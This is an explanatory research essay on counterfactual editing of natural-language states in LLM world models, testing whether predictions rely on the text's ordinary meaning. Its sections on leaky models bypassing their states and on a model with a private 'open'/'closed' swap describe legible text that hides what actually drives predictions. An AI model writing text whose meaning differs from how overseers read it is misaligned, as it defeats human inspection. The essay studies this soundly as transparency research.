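# Counterfactual editing of natural-language world states as a test of transparency

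## Textual world states and the question the test asks

A world model is a system that predicts what an environment will do next, given what has happened so far and an action. Its usual purpose is planning: an agent can compare the predicted results of several actions before it takes any of them. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI concerned with learning to act, a policy maps states to actions, and a world model maps a state and an action to whatever follows. (Some researchers also use the phrase for a representation of the world inside a neural network, which is a different thing.)

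Many recent world models are large language models that simulate mostly textual environments, such as web pages, command lines and adventure games. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and identifies its distinguishing feature as the simulation of events in text that can be "read, edited, verified". Some of these systems also generate a written description of the current situation, called the textual state, and predict from it. A list of statements such as "the fridge is closed" looks transparent. If it is, a person can inspect the basis of a prediction before relying on it. Counterfactual editing tests this transparency. The tester changes one statement in the textual state, runs the prediction again, and checks whether the result changes as a human reader of the text would expect.

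### Why a world model needs a state

Most environments show only part of their state at a time, so the latest observation may not be enough to predict what happens next. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. The game engine places objects at random in cabinets, drawers and fridges, whose contents stay hidden until the player goes to them. A closed fridge looks the same whether or not it contains milk, and the player can work out which is the case only from the history, the full record of past observations and actions. Because the history keeps growing, a summary of it is useful.

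The classical ideal for that summary is a belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible condition of the environment, given the history. In the version Kumar and colleagues built by hand, a missing object is at first equally likely to be in any of the places where it might be. If the player looks in one place and finds nothing, the probability for that place drops to zero and the others rise proportionally.

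A learned state can get by with less. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Belief States for World Models*, ask only for what they call predictive sufficiency. Write h for the history, s for the state, a for the action and o′ for the next observation. The state is sufficient if, for every history and action,

p(o′ | h, a) = p(o′ | s, a).

Once the state is known, the history adds nothing to the prediction. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) extend this requirement to a whole sequence of future observations. They say explicitly that the state need not recover the true condition of the environment, only preserve the differences between histories that affect future observations.

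This condition does not involve a human reader. A system could write "table" for every fridge and "fridge" for every table when it generates the state, then reverse the swap when it predicts. Its states could be perfectly sufficient, but anyone who read them literally would be wrong about where the milk is.

### Encoder, transition, decoder

A world model with a textual state works in three stages:

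- The encoder turns the history into a state: h → s.
- The transition updates the state for an action: (s, a) → s′.
- The decoder turns the updated state into a predicted observation: (s′, a) → o′.

In Gao and colleagues' system, one language model performs all three, with a different prompt for each. The encoder prompt contains the history and a fixed vocabulary of predicates, such as at(entity, room), closed(container) and in(object, container). The model is instructed to list only facts that the history supports, even if the list is incomplete. Gao and colleagues matched the vocabulary to the game's simulator so that they could score the states, but their method would also work with free prose. The decoder receives the action a second time because the game's reply depends on it. For example, "look" produces a description of the whole room, while "open fridge" produces a line or two.

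Training rewards the encoder mainly for states from which the later stages predict the next observation well, with smaller rewards for qualities such as avoiding redundant facts. The model is given no correct states to imitate. Wang and colleagues first train their model to imitate states and updates generated by a stronger model, GPT-5.2, and then train it on a similar principle. Their transition outputs only a list of changes, which ordinary code applies to the state, so untouched statements carry over word for word.

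### The kitchen, and the steps of the test

Suppose that a player in a text game has opened the fridge, seen milk, and shut the door again. The encoder produces three statements:

- The player is in the kitchen.
- The fridge is closed.
- The milk is in the fridge.

The action is "open fridge". The transition replaces the second statement with "the fridge is open", and the decoder generates a reply in which the player opens the fridge and finds milk inside.

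The tester then goes back to the original state, replaces the third statement with "the milk is on the table", and runs the same action. A reader expects the fridge to open as before, but without the milk in it, and does not expect the player to turn up in another room. The fridge may still contain something else, such as cheese, because the list can be incomplete. The reply need not mention the table, because opening a fridge normally reveals only what is inside.

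In general form the test runs as follows.

1. Run the encoder on a history and keep the textual state.
2. Pick an action, run the transition and the decoder, and record the prediction.
3. Pick a statement in the state and write its replacement. This is the edit.
4. Before anyone sees a new prediction, write down the expected change: what should differ, going by the ordinary meaning of the text, and what should stay the same.
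5. Run the transition and the decoder on the edited state, with the action and the rest of the input held fixed.
6. Compare the actual change in the prediction with the expected one.
7. Repeat over many states, and include control edits that should change nothing, such as rewording the third statement as "the fridge contains the milk".

Step 5 follows a standard account of causation. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) describe X as a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Here X is a statement and Y is the prediction. Steps 4 and 6 also require the prediction to change in a particular way. Somebody has to specify that change in advance, and it matters a good deal who does so and how.

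The edit also makes the state conflict with the history, in which the milk is still in the fridge. If the later stages have access to both, a prediction that ignores the edit may come from the history. The cleanest case is therefore strict mediation, where predictions depend on the history only through the textual state.

### Accurate, used, and used as read

People who call a textual state transparent may have any of three properties in mind. The text is *accurate* if it agrees with the world. It is *used* if predictions depend on it. It is *used as read* if predictions depend on its ordinary meaning, so that changing the meaning changes the predictions to match. Text that is used as read is also used, but none of the properties otherwise implies another, as four versions of the kitchen show. In all four, the original state places the milk in the fridge and the edited state places it on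 the table.

| Where the milk really is | Prediction from the original state | Prediction from the edited state | What holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge | Milk inside | No milk inside | Accurate, used, used as read |
| Fridge | Milk inside | Milk inside | Accurate, not used |
| Fridge | Milk inside | The fridge is locked | Accurate, used, not used as read |
| Table | Milk inside | No milk inside | Inaccurate, used, used as read |

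The second row could occur because the decoder has access to the history, or because fridges in the training games nearly always held milk and the model predicts milk whatever the state contains. The third row could plausibly result from an accident of training. Suppose that, in the training games, milk appeared only in fridges without locks. The statement about the milk would then be a good sign that the door will open, and a model trained on predictive success might come to rely on it for that. Its prediction would depend on the statement's correlation with the absence of a lock rather than on the statement's meaning.

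Before the edit, the first three rows are identical in their text, in how well it matches the kitchen, and in how correct the first prediction is. So nobody can tell which row describes the system by reading the state, however carefully, or by scoring it against the facts.

Gao and colleagues compare each textual state with the simulator's own record of the facts needed to produce the next observation. They report an F1 score, which combines the share of listed facts that are correct with the share of needed facts that are listed. Their largest strictly mediated model, tested on games from the TextWorld platform, scored 0.411 on its states and 0.752 on its predicted observations. The two scores cover different facts, so the gap between them has no exact meaning. Still, it is puzzling that the predictions scored so much higher than the states they are based on. The model may fill in typical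 details from its training, or the states may carry information in a form that the score does not credit, but which explanation is right cannot be determined from these scores.

In one of the states that Gao and colleagues print, the player has just walked from a bathroom into a corridor. The state contains six facts, including "fried(cookbook)", which is absurd, and "on(toilet)", which omits either what is on the toilet or what the toilet is on. Two more facts also lack an argument. The model still correctly predicted a view of the corridor, though it got some of the details wrong. Presumably the prediction depended on "at(corridor)" and not on "fried(cookbook)". But this is a guess from reading the state, and it is unclear whether reading a state reliably shows which facts the model used. One could check by deleting or changing the cookbook fact and running the model again.

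Millière and Buckner illustrate the underlying mistake with block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but this would not show that the pond uses the word. Their comparison is about the internal activations of neural networks, from which researchers can often decode facts that the network may never use. Written states are easier to decode because they are already in English or close to it, so it is more tempting to skip the second question, whether the system uses what they say.

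Correct predictions are not enough to show that a system has a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a lookup table of move sequences could predict every tic-tac-toe position perfectly, but that it would be unhelpful to say the table has a model of the game. They also turn to interventions to establish whether a representation plays a causal role in the output.

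The fourth row, in which false text drives the prediction, has a partial real counterpart. Wang and colleagues inserted a made-up outside shock, costing $5,000 a week, into the textual state of a simulated company. In a version of their model that feeds each predicted state into the next step, forecast quality fell by an average of 11.1 points on a 100-point scale. In their final model it fell by 1.7. An irrelevant insertion about latency had almost no effect on either. So at least the first model used the false statement. It is harder to say whether the model used it as a reader would understand it, because the reported quantity is the loss of accuracy, and a forecast can get worse in many ways. A reader would expect the forecast to show roughly $5,000 less cash for each week that passes.

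### Where the idea comes from

Researchers were editing represented situations and checking the consequences before textual states came into use. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested two older language models, BART and T5, on short texts about beakers of coloured liquid. They took two texts that began alike, one ending with the first beaker drained and the other with the second. They then replaced some of the vectors the model had computed for the first text, those for the words describing the second beaker, with the matching vectors from the other text. The mixed vectors corresponded to no written text, but if they represented the situation, both beakers should now count as empty, and the model should generate no further instruction to pour from either. With T5, 75.4% of the generated instructions were consistent with two empty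 beakers, against 37.9% and 29.1% from the unmixed vectors. With BART, 57.7% were consistent, against 20.4% and 16.1%. The expectation came from the meaning of the situation, much as in the kitchen example, but the experimenters edited vectors that no one can read.

A year later, in *Language Modeling with Latent Situations*, the same three authors prompted GPT-3 to write a description of the people and objects in a text before continuing it (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2022). With only twelve annotated examples, this reduced incoherent continuations in a text game by 8.2%. The original text remained in the prompt next to the description, so the continuation could depend on either.

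Textual world models in the present sense mostly date from 2025 and 2026, and not all of them have a state to edit. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trains a model to simulate seven kinds of software environment, from command lines to phone screens. The model predicts each observation from the entire interaction history and keeps no separate summary. The systems of Gao and colleagues (June 2026) and Wang and colleagues (October 2026) instead generate a textual state and then withhold the history from later stages.

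## Whether predictions can bypass the text

If the later stages have no access to the history, they cannot recover a fact that the encoder leaves out of the state. Gao and colleagues compared models with this restriction to models without it, and scored both their predictions and their states.

### Three architectures

A model with no state predicts the next observation directly from the history and the action. It offers a tester nothing to edit.

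A leaky model generates a state but still has access to the history when it makes a prediction. In Gao and colleagues' version, one prompt contains the whole history, and the model outputs the state, the updated state and the predicted observation in a single response. The history in the prompt is a bypass because information from it can reach the prediction without passing through the text.

A strictly mediated model runs the three stages as separate calls. Only the encoder's prompt contains the history. The probability of a prediction then factorises:

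p(o′ | h, a) = Σ<sub>s</sub> Σ<sub>s′</sub> p(s | h) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(o′ | s′, a).

The three factors are the probabilities that the encoder produces the state s from the history h, that the transition produces the updated state s′ from s and the action a, and that the decoder produces the observation o′ from s′ and a. The sums run over all the states s and updated states s′ that the model might generate. The history appears only in the first factor, whereas in a leaky model it appears in all three.

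Anyone can check for strict mediation by checking what each prompt contains. The action itself remains a smaller route around the text. A player who types "take block of cheese from workbench" has probably seen cheese on the workbench, so a decoder could generate the right reply by rephrasing the command. If a tester deletes the cheese from the state, the prediction might not change, even though the decoder never had access to the history. "Open fridge" is a safer test action because it does not reveal what is inside.

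*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) imposes the same restriction as Wang and colleagues, but on an agent whose beliefs come from an exact probability calculation outside the language model. The paper's proof that the agent can plan optimally no longer holds if the language model also sees the raw history.

### What strict mediation guarantees

In Proposition 1, Gao and colleagues state that a strictly mediated model with optimal predictions must have a sufficient state. Predictions are optimal if they match the true probabilities for every history and action, and a state is sufficient if the history adds nothing once the state is known.

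For simplicity, assume the encoder always produces the same state from the same history. If one history ends with milk in the fridge and another with the fridge empty, but the encoder produces the same state for both, the later stages receive identical input and make identical predictions. Those predictions must be wrong about at least one of the two fridges. An optimal model therefore cannot produce the same state for histories that lead to different observations.

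Gao and colleagues extend the claim to encoders that choose at random among several states, but this extension seems too strong. Suppose that after one history the fridge certainly contains milk, and that after another it is equally likely to contain milk or cheese. After the second history, the encoder writes "milk" half the time and "cheese" half the time, and the decoder treats the text as true. Averaged over the possible states, the predictions are exactly right for both histories. But someone who reads "the milk is in the fridge" cannot tell whether the encoder had evidence or was guessing, so knowing the history would still improve their predictions. This does not affect Gao and colleagues' test scores, because during testing their models always generate the most probable text and so produce one state per history.

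Real models are not optimal, so a bound matters more in practice. Let ε be the average prediction error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Under strict mediation,

I(o′; h | s, a) ≤ ε.

The left-hand side is a conditional mutual information, which measures how much the history would still add to the best possible prediction from the state and the action. The proof splits ε into two nonnegative parts, the information that the state lacks and the information that the state contains but the later stages misuse, so neither part can exceed ε. The bound also holds for stochastic encoders because ε is calculated for each state before averaging.

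For example, suppose the milk is in the fridge after half the histories and on the table after the other half. If the state never mentions milk, the best prediction is fifty-fifty, and both sides of the inequality equal one bit. If the state always gives the correct location but the decoder ignores it and predicts fifty-fifty, ε is still one bit, but the left-hand side is zero. So a small ε guarantees a nearly sufficient state, but a large ε could come from either stage.

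Leaky models come with no such guarantee. Gao and colleagues prove this in Proposition 2 by constructing a model whose encoder produces the same string after every history and whose decoder ignores that string and predicts from the history. Its predictions are optimal, but its state contains no information. This construction fails under strict mediation, because a decoder that received only a fixed string and the action would have to make the same prediction for every kitchen, given the same action.

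Proposition 2 shows only that a leaky model can end up with an empty state. Experiments are needed to determine whether training pushes real models in that direction.

### Training a model to predict through text

Strict mediation is easy to impose but hard to train. Neural networks normally learn by tracing an error back through every step that contributed to it and adjusting each step slightly. A written state interrupts this calculation because the model either generates a given word or does not, so the choice of word cannot be adjusted slightly.

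Gao and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning, in a variant of a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO a model generates several answers to one prompt, a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the better-than-average answers more likely. Their variant, factorised GRPO, builds a tree:

1. From one history, the encoder generates four states.
2. From each state, the transition generates four updated states.
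3. From each updated state, the decoder generates four observations, which makes 64 in all.
4. A rule-based parser extracts facts from each predicted observation and from the real one. The F1 score between the two sets is the main reward.
5. The method compares each output only with its siblings, the alternatives generated from the same input, and adjusts the model towards the better ones.

The last step isolates each stage's contribution by comparing only states produced from the same parent. Updated states derived from different encoded states cannot be compared fairly, because one may have had a better starting point.

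Several smaller rewards, each with a weight of 0.1, shape the text. One of them depends on deleting facts one at a time, which is already a simple kind of edit. Another, the support reward, measures how many of the facts in the predicted observation also appear in the updated state. If the state is not a properly formatted list of facts, the model loses these smaller rewards and half of the main reward. Training the 4-billion-parameter model this way took 1.58 times as much computation per step as training its leaky counterpart.

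### Equal predictions, unequal states

The experiments used two text games whose simulators record the full state of the world. These were TextWorld, here a cooking game, and ScienceWorld, a game of school science experiments. Gao and colleagues trained models with 0.5, 4 and 32 billion parameters. They measured difficulty by the number of facts needed to produce the next observation. The table gives F1 scores for the hardest groups, which need at least four facts in TextWorld and at least thirty in ScienceWorld.

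| Game and model size | Observation, no state | Observation, leaky | Observation, strict | State, leaky | State, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld, 0.5B | 0.413 | 0.402 | 0.397 | 0.170 | 0.221 |
| TextWorld, 4B | 0.634 | 0.633 | 0.614 | 0.271 | 0.329 |
| TextWorld, 32B | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.706 | 0.425 | 0.531 |
| ScienceWorld, 0.5B | 0.197 | 0.167 | 0.200 | 0.070 | 0.102 |
| ScienceWorld, 4B | 0.562 | 0.356 | 0.728 | 0.365 | 0.574 |
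| ScienceWorld, 32B | 0.565 | 0.561 | 0.775 | 0.415 | 0.624 |

The 4B models on TextWorld give the clearest evidence that good predictions can coexist with poor states. The leaky model's predictions were slightly better, but the strict model's states scored 21% higher. Choosing between the two on predictions alone would have favored the model with worse states. The largest improvement in state quality, 57%, came from the 4B models on ScienceWorld, but the strict model's predictions were also twice as good there, so that result is weaker evidence.

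Two other results suggest that the leaky models used the bypass. When the next observation depended on more facts, the strict models compressed the history less. The correlation between actual and ideal compression was 0.62 for the strict models and 0.18 for the leaky models, whose states were often too short. The gap between strict and leaky models also widened when they had to predict several steps ahead. At nine steps, the 4B strict model's state score on TextWorld was 0.210, compared with 0.106 for the leaky one. Gao and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training and use. A leaky model is trained on the real history, but to predict further ahead it has to add its own earlier predictions, including their mistakes, to that history. A strict model works from a state and an action in both training and use.

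None of this measures the bypass directly. The leaky models' states were poor but far from empty, and the two kinds of model also differed in prompting and training, with one giving a single response and the other using three separate calls. A more direct check would be to edit the leaky model's state and leave its history unchanged. If its prediction stayed the same under edits that changed the strict model's prediction, the bypass would be the natural explanation.

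Even the strict models' states score low, but it is hard to tell how serious a problem this is, because the score credits only the facts that the next observation requires and penalizes a good state for keeping facts it will need later. If a state lists ten true facts and the reply to "open fridge" requires two of them, all the needed facts are present, but only a fifth of the listed facts are needed, so the F1 score is 0.33. A perfectly accurate state could therefore score no better than the ones in the table. This may be part of why the 32B strict model scored higher on the hard TextWorld items (0.531) than on the full range (0.411), since harder items require more of what the state contains.

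Some of the states are bad, though. A strictly mediated model produced one containing "fried(cookbook)", but the state still led to the right room. Gao and colleagues print it next to a leaky model's state for the same history, which is tidy but wrong. The leaky model's state places the player in the bathroom, carrying a cookbook, when the player has already left for the corridor, and the model went on to predict a view of the bathroom.

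The strict model's prediction also included an exit to the north and a light bulb. The exit matches the fact in the state that the kitchen is north of the corridor. Nothing in the state corresponds to the light bulb, so the decoder presumably filled it in from training. Moving the kitchen to the east in the text would show whether the exit depends on that fact.

### A model that swaps "open" and "closed"

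Even if a model is strictly mediated, its predictions are optimal and its state is sufficient, the text may not mean what it appears to mean, as in the earlier case of "fridge" and "table".

To make that case exact, take any strictly mediated model and let π be the operation that exchanges "open" and "closed" wherever they occur in a state. Build a second model from it as follows. Wherever the original encoder produces s, the new one produces π(s). The new transition undoes the swap, updates the state as before, and swaps the words again. The new decoder undoes the swap and then predicts as before. The two swaps cancel out, so for every history and action

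p<sub>swapped</sub>(o′ | h, a) = p<sub>original</sub>(o′ | h, a).

The swap loses no information either, because anyone who knows about it can reverse it. If the original state was sufficient, so is the new one. The error ε is the same, and Proposition 1 and the bound apply to both models.

In the kitchen, the player has shut the fridge with the milk inside. The swapped encoder writes "the fridge is open". Given the action "open fridge", the model correctly predicts that the door opens and reveals the milk. The tester then changes "open" to "closed".

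| Statement in the state | Reader's expectation for "open fridge" | Swapped model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "The fridge is open" (original) | The fridge is already open | The fridge opens, with milk inside |
| "The fridge is closed" (edited) | The fridge opens, with milk inside | The fridge is already open |

The prediction depends on the edited word and changes by as much as a reader would expect, but in the opposite direction. No measure of predictive accuracy can distinguish this model from the original. The model would also pass a test that checked only whether the edit changed the prediction, so the expected change has to include a direction.

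Comparing the state with the facts would also catch the swap, since the state describes a closed fridge as open. But this requires a record of the facts, which a simulator has and most real settings lack. The comparison also doesn't show why the state is wrong, because an encoder that is mistaken about the fridge and an encoder with a private vocabulary produce the same false sentence. The edit distinguishes the two cases, because a decoder that takes words in their ordinary sense will respond to "closed" by predicting that the fridge opens.

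### How likely is a private vocabulary?

A complete swap is an artificial example, but researchers have studied the same problem in systems that combine neural networks with explicit logical rules. They call it a reasoning shortcut, in which the system satisfies every rule even though its internal concepts have the wrong meanings. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) explains that a designer may name a concept "pedestrian" or "red_light", but training may not tie the concept to that name, even when the model performs almost perfectly.

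Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give an example with four outputs meant to stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The only rules are that the first and last outputs must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. If each digit is used once, eight assignments satisfy both rules, but only one is intended. Takemura et al. also prove that ruling out every swap of two concepts does not guarantee the intended meanings, because three or more concepts may have traded places in a cycle. This suggests that checking a few pairs of opposites in a textual state would not be enough, since a model might use "fridge" for the table, "table" for the cupboard and "cupboard" for the fridge.

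Whether training would lead there depends partly on where it starts. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) analysed a two-player game in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends the message "push red" or "push blue". An executor reads the message and pushes a button. Both receive a reward if the button matches the shape, whatever the message was, so reversing the meanings of the two messages works as well as keeping them.

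Suppose the instructor initially uses the messages in their ordinary sense with probability x, and the executor does so with probability y. Jacob and colleagues prove that if x + y is less than 1, training leads both players to the reversed meanings. So an executor that initially obeys "push red" 70% of the time will end up always doing the opposite if its instructor starts at 20%. The drift disappeared when one executor served two instructors whose tasks required opposite buttons for the same shape.

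The systems of Gao and colleagues start from a much better position because their language models already use "open" in its ordinary sense, and one decoder has to handle many games and actions. The support reward also discourages swapping "open" and "closed", since the model loses some of it if the predicted observation describes the fridge as open while the updated state lists it as closed. But the reward covers only facts that appear in the next observation, and it has a small weight.

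Rewarding accuracy alone puts limited pressure on a model to write valid states. When Gao and colleagues trained the 4B strict model on TextWorld only to predict observations, most of its states were not valid lists of facts. Its next-step predictions still scored 0.733, compared with 0.729 when it was trained with all the rewards. An invalid state may be legible, since a single repeated fact breaks the format, but the model evidently did not need a valid list to predict one step ahead. The extra rewards did help with predictions further ahead, raising the score at nine steps from 0.408 to 0.570.

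Smaller departures from ordinary meaning seem more likely than a wholesale swap, and harder to notice. In an experiment in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), a speaker described an image so that a listener could pick it out. The descriptions were fluent and accurate, but a listener trained with the speaker scored 0.96, against 0.88 for a human listener. The trained listener apparently picked up information in the text that people did not.

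### ABBEL: an agent that acts from its own summary

Strict mediation is also possible outside world models. In Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues' *ABBEL* (2025), a language model plays games and solves tasks from a written summary, called a belief state. After each turn, the model writes a new belief state from the previous one, its last action and the resulting observation. In a separate call, it chooses its next action using only the task instructions and the new belief state. Gao and colleagues' encoder, by contrast, rereads the whole history.

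Lidayan and colleagues tried this on three models, without further training, in five environments ranging from Wordle to customer service. By the twentieth step, the beliefs averaged 21% of the length of the full history for DeepSeek V3, 27% for DeepSeek R1 and 52% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Success fell by up to 50%, 58% and 17% respectively, compared with the same models given the full history. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the drops may well be smaller for current ones.

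The researchers traced many of the failures to omissions and errors in the beliefs. In one game of Mastermind, where the player must deduce a four-digit code, the secret was 4518. R1 had correctly narrowed the possibilities to codes beginning with 45. It then guessed 4517, and the feedback was that exactly three digits were in the right place. Of the remaining codes, only 4518, 4527 and 4537 fit that feedback. But R1's reasoning included feedback on a guess it had never made, so it dropped 4518 and kept the other two. Since the next action depends only on the belief, the agent could not check earlier turns to correct the mistake. It could recover only if later feedback contradicted the belief, and that uses up turns.

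They also tested a leaky setup, in which the model wrote beliefs but could still see the full history. R1 often went back to the history and worked everything out again. In one Wordle game, its belief already had four of the five letters in the right places, but its reasoning started over from the first guess. This is the closest either set of experiments comes to showing a model bypassing the text. The evidence still comes from reading, in this case the model's reasoning, and editing the belief would be a stronger check.

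Training narrowed the gap between using the full history and using beliefs alone. In a collaborative programming task, a 7-billion-parameter model passed 51.9% of the hidden tests with the full history and 45.5% with beliefs alone. Adding a reward for informative beliefs raised the beliefs-only score to 47.9%. In Combination Lock, a three-character game similar to Wordle, the agent made 9.7 wrong attempts per game with the full history, 10.8 with beliefs, and 9.0 with beliefs when it was also rewarded for accurate beliefs.

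Only one of the two rewards penalizes a private vocabulary. In the programming task, the reward depends on how well the model can reconstruct the latest observation from its new belief. A model that swapped "open" and "closed" would earn the same reward, because it could undo its own swap. In Combination Lock, a separate model, Gemini 3 Flash, converts the belief into a list of the characters still possible at each position, and an ordinary program compares that list with the correct one. A belief written in a private vocabulary would fail because Gemini has no access to that vocabulary.

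## Choosing and making the edit

The choice of edit limits what the test can reveal. For example, a tester can expose the model that swaps "open" and "closed" by replacing one word with the other, but not by deleting the sentence about the fridge door. Without that sentence, a reader doesn't know whether the door is open and would accept almost any reply to "open fridge".

### Kinds of edit

Take the closed fridge with the milk inside, and add a second object so that there is something to swap:

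- The player is in the kitchen.
- The fridge is closed.
- The milk is in the fridge.
- The cheese is on the table.

The action is again "open fridge".

| Edit | Change to the state | What a reader expects |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Remove "The milk is in the fridge" | The fridge opens, with or without milk |
| Insertion | Add "The boots are in the fridge" | Milk and boots inside |
| Substitution | Replace the third statement with "The milk is on the table" | No milk inside |
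| Negation | Replace it with "The milk is not in the fridge" | No milk inside |
| Swap | Exchange "milk" and "cheese" | Cheese inside, no milk |
| Whole-state replacement | Use the state from a game in which the player shut eggs in the fridge | Eggs inside |

Deletion requires no new text, so a program can do it, but the result is hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues' encoder prompt allows an incomplete state, so a missing statement about milk does not mean there is no milk. If the milk disappears from the prediction, the prediction depended on the statement. If the milk remains, the prediction may never have depended on the statement, or the model may now be filling the gap with what a fridge usually contains, as human readers do.

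Inserting an object gives clearer evidence, especially if the object is unlikely. If boots appear in the prediction only after the tester adds a sentence that puts them in the fridge, they came from that sentence. This shows that the later stages can use a statement of that form, but not that they used the statements already there.

The substitution both removes the milk from the fridge and puts it on the table. "Open fridge" shows only whether the milk has left the fridge. Running the same edit with "look" would also check whether it is on the table.

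Negating "the milk is in the fridge" adds only the word "not". "Milk" and "fridge" still appear together, so a model that responds only to which nouns occur together would still predict milk. Some state formats don't allow this edit. Gao and colleagues' vocabulary has opposites such as open and closed, or edible and inedible, but no "not", so a tester can reverse closed(fridge) but can't negate in(milk, fridge). Wang and colleagues use free-text keys and values in two of their three environments, so a tester could make either kind of edit there.

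A swap changes only which object is paired with which place, so the state keeps the same words and length. If the prediction switches from milk to cheese, the presence of the word "cheese" cannot explain the switch, because the word was there before the edit.

Replacing the whole state with one the model wrote after another history keeps the text in the model's own wording and as consistent as its states usually are. In a leaky model, this edit measures how much information bypasses the state. If the prediction still contains milk when the state describes eggs, the milk probably came from the history. Under strict mediation, however, the result is known in advance, because the later stages receive the same input as they would after the other history and must make the same prediction. The edit also doesn't expose a private vocabulary, because the encoder uses it in both states.

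Every edit should keep to the format the model was trained on. In Gao and colleagues' TextWorld experiments, a state is a list of predicates whose arguments have at most three words each. If a tester adds "the player moved the milk to the table" as an ordinary sentence, the prediction may change because the format is unfamiliar.

### Edits that should change nothing

A paraphrase such as "the fridge contains the milk" should not change the prediction. Even a fixed vocabulary allows some paraphrases. In Gao and colleagues' format, north_of(kitchen, corridor) and south_of(corridor, kitchen) describe the same layout. If replacing one with the other changes the predicted exits, the prediction depends on the wording as well as the meaning.

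Reordering the statements should also have no effect if they all describe the same moment, though in a series of events the order is part of the meaning. Language models process text in sequence, so order may affect their output anyway. The tester can use the size of this effect as a baseline. If moving the milk sentence to the top of the list changes the prediction in 10% of cases, and substitutions also change it in 10% of cases, the substitution result is no evidence that the model uses the text as read.

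The tester can also change something irrelevant, for example by moving the cheese from the table to a shelf. Whether a change is irrelevant depends on the action and on what the tester measures. The cheese's location matters for "look" but not for "open fridge". Wang and colleagues inserted an irrelevant false statement about latency, the delay in a simulated company's service. The company's weekly reports include a latency figure, so a reader might well expect the predicted report to change. But the score would not include that change, because it covers only cash, individual subscribers, enterprise seats and open issues. The near-zero effect they found means that the false statement did not affect those four numbers, though other parts of the prediction may have changed.

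### Before or after the transition

The tester can edit either the encoder's state or the updated state that the transition produces. Editing the updated state tests only the decoder. Editing the encoder's state also tests the transition, because the change has to survive the update before it can affect the prediction.

Suppose that an edit moving the milk to the table works when made after the transition but not before it. The transition must have lost the change, and the tester can confirm this by reading the updated state. This can happen in Gao and colleagues' system because the transition regenerates the whole state, including facts that the action does not affect. In Wang and colleagues' final model, ordinary code copies every untouched statement. A false statement inserted after encoding, where they inserted theirs, therefore reaches the decoder word for word unless the transition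 lists a change to it.

A correct transition sometimes erases an edit. Whether the fridge starts open or closed, it is open after "open fridge". The decoder receives only the updated state and the action, so it can distinguish "you open the fridge" from "the fridge is already open" only if the updated state records whether the door was already open. Gao and colleagues' vocabulary has no predicate for this, so in their system an edit to the door before "open fridge" might change nothing even if every stage relies on the literal meaning of the text. "Look" would be a better action, because it leaves the door alone and the room description includes the contents of open containers.

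Editing the door after the transition creates a different problem, because the decoder receives the action "open fridge" together with a statement that the fridge is closed. A reader might conclude that the door is stuck or that the state contains a mistake, so it is hard to say which prediction would be correct.

### One changed fact implies others

Suppose the kitchen state also contains "only the cheese is on the table". An edit that moves the milk to the table would contradict that statement. If the model then predicts that only the cheese is on the table, it may have ignored the edit, or it may have read both statements and followed the unedited one.

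Repairing the rest of the state to match an edit can give away the answer. Wang and colleagues' states contain inferred trends and unstated consequences as well as observed facts. If a state describes a company's cash as stable and a tester inserts a new cost of $5,000 a week, leaving "stable" in place makes the state inconsistent. Replacing it with "cash will fall by $5,000 next week" fixes the inconsistency, but the decoder then only has to copy the number, so a correct forecast would no longer show that the model had inferred the effect of the cost.

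A reasonable compromise is to repair statements about the present and delete statements about the outcome. It also helps to run the edit both with and without repairs and report the results separately. If the prediction changes to match the edit only when the repairs are made, it probably depends on the other statements too.

Contradictory states may also be unfamiliar to the model. During training, Gao and colleagues turn each fact into a short sentence and use a separate classifier to judge every pair. Their deduplication reward falls when one sentence in a pair implies or contradicts the other. A model trained this way has had an incentive to avoid contradictions, so it could respond erratically to one. A tester could use the same classifier to find conflicts that an edit has introduced, but checking pairs can miss a conflict that only appears when three facts are combined, such as "the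 milk is on the table", "the table is in the garden" and "the milk is in the kitchen".

Researchers who edit facts stored inside language models call these further changes ripple effects. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the footballer Lionel Messi. If an edit gives him a new team, the model should also revise the league he plays in and perhaps his country of residence. The paper's benchmark contains 4,000 edits, with an average of about 19 to 27 questions each, checking that implied facts changed and neighbouring facts did not. Methods that altered the models' weights scored between 38% and 66% on average. The best results came from leaving the weights alone and starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact. With the LLaMA model, this beat the weight-editing method ROME by an average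 of 29 points.

An edit to a textual state resembles the "Imagine that" method, because the new fact is in the model's input. With GPT-3, that method did well overall, averaging between 78% and 90% on the benchmark's three groups of facts, but it scored only 33%, 69% and 31% on questions that required a logical inference from the edit. GPT-3 declined to answer such questions in 49 of 100 sampled responses. The models tested are more than three years old, and current ones may do better.

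The problem persists for edits to weights. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods on GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters. On average, the methods changed 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed and disturbed 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. Even the best of the five disturbed 54.5%.

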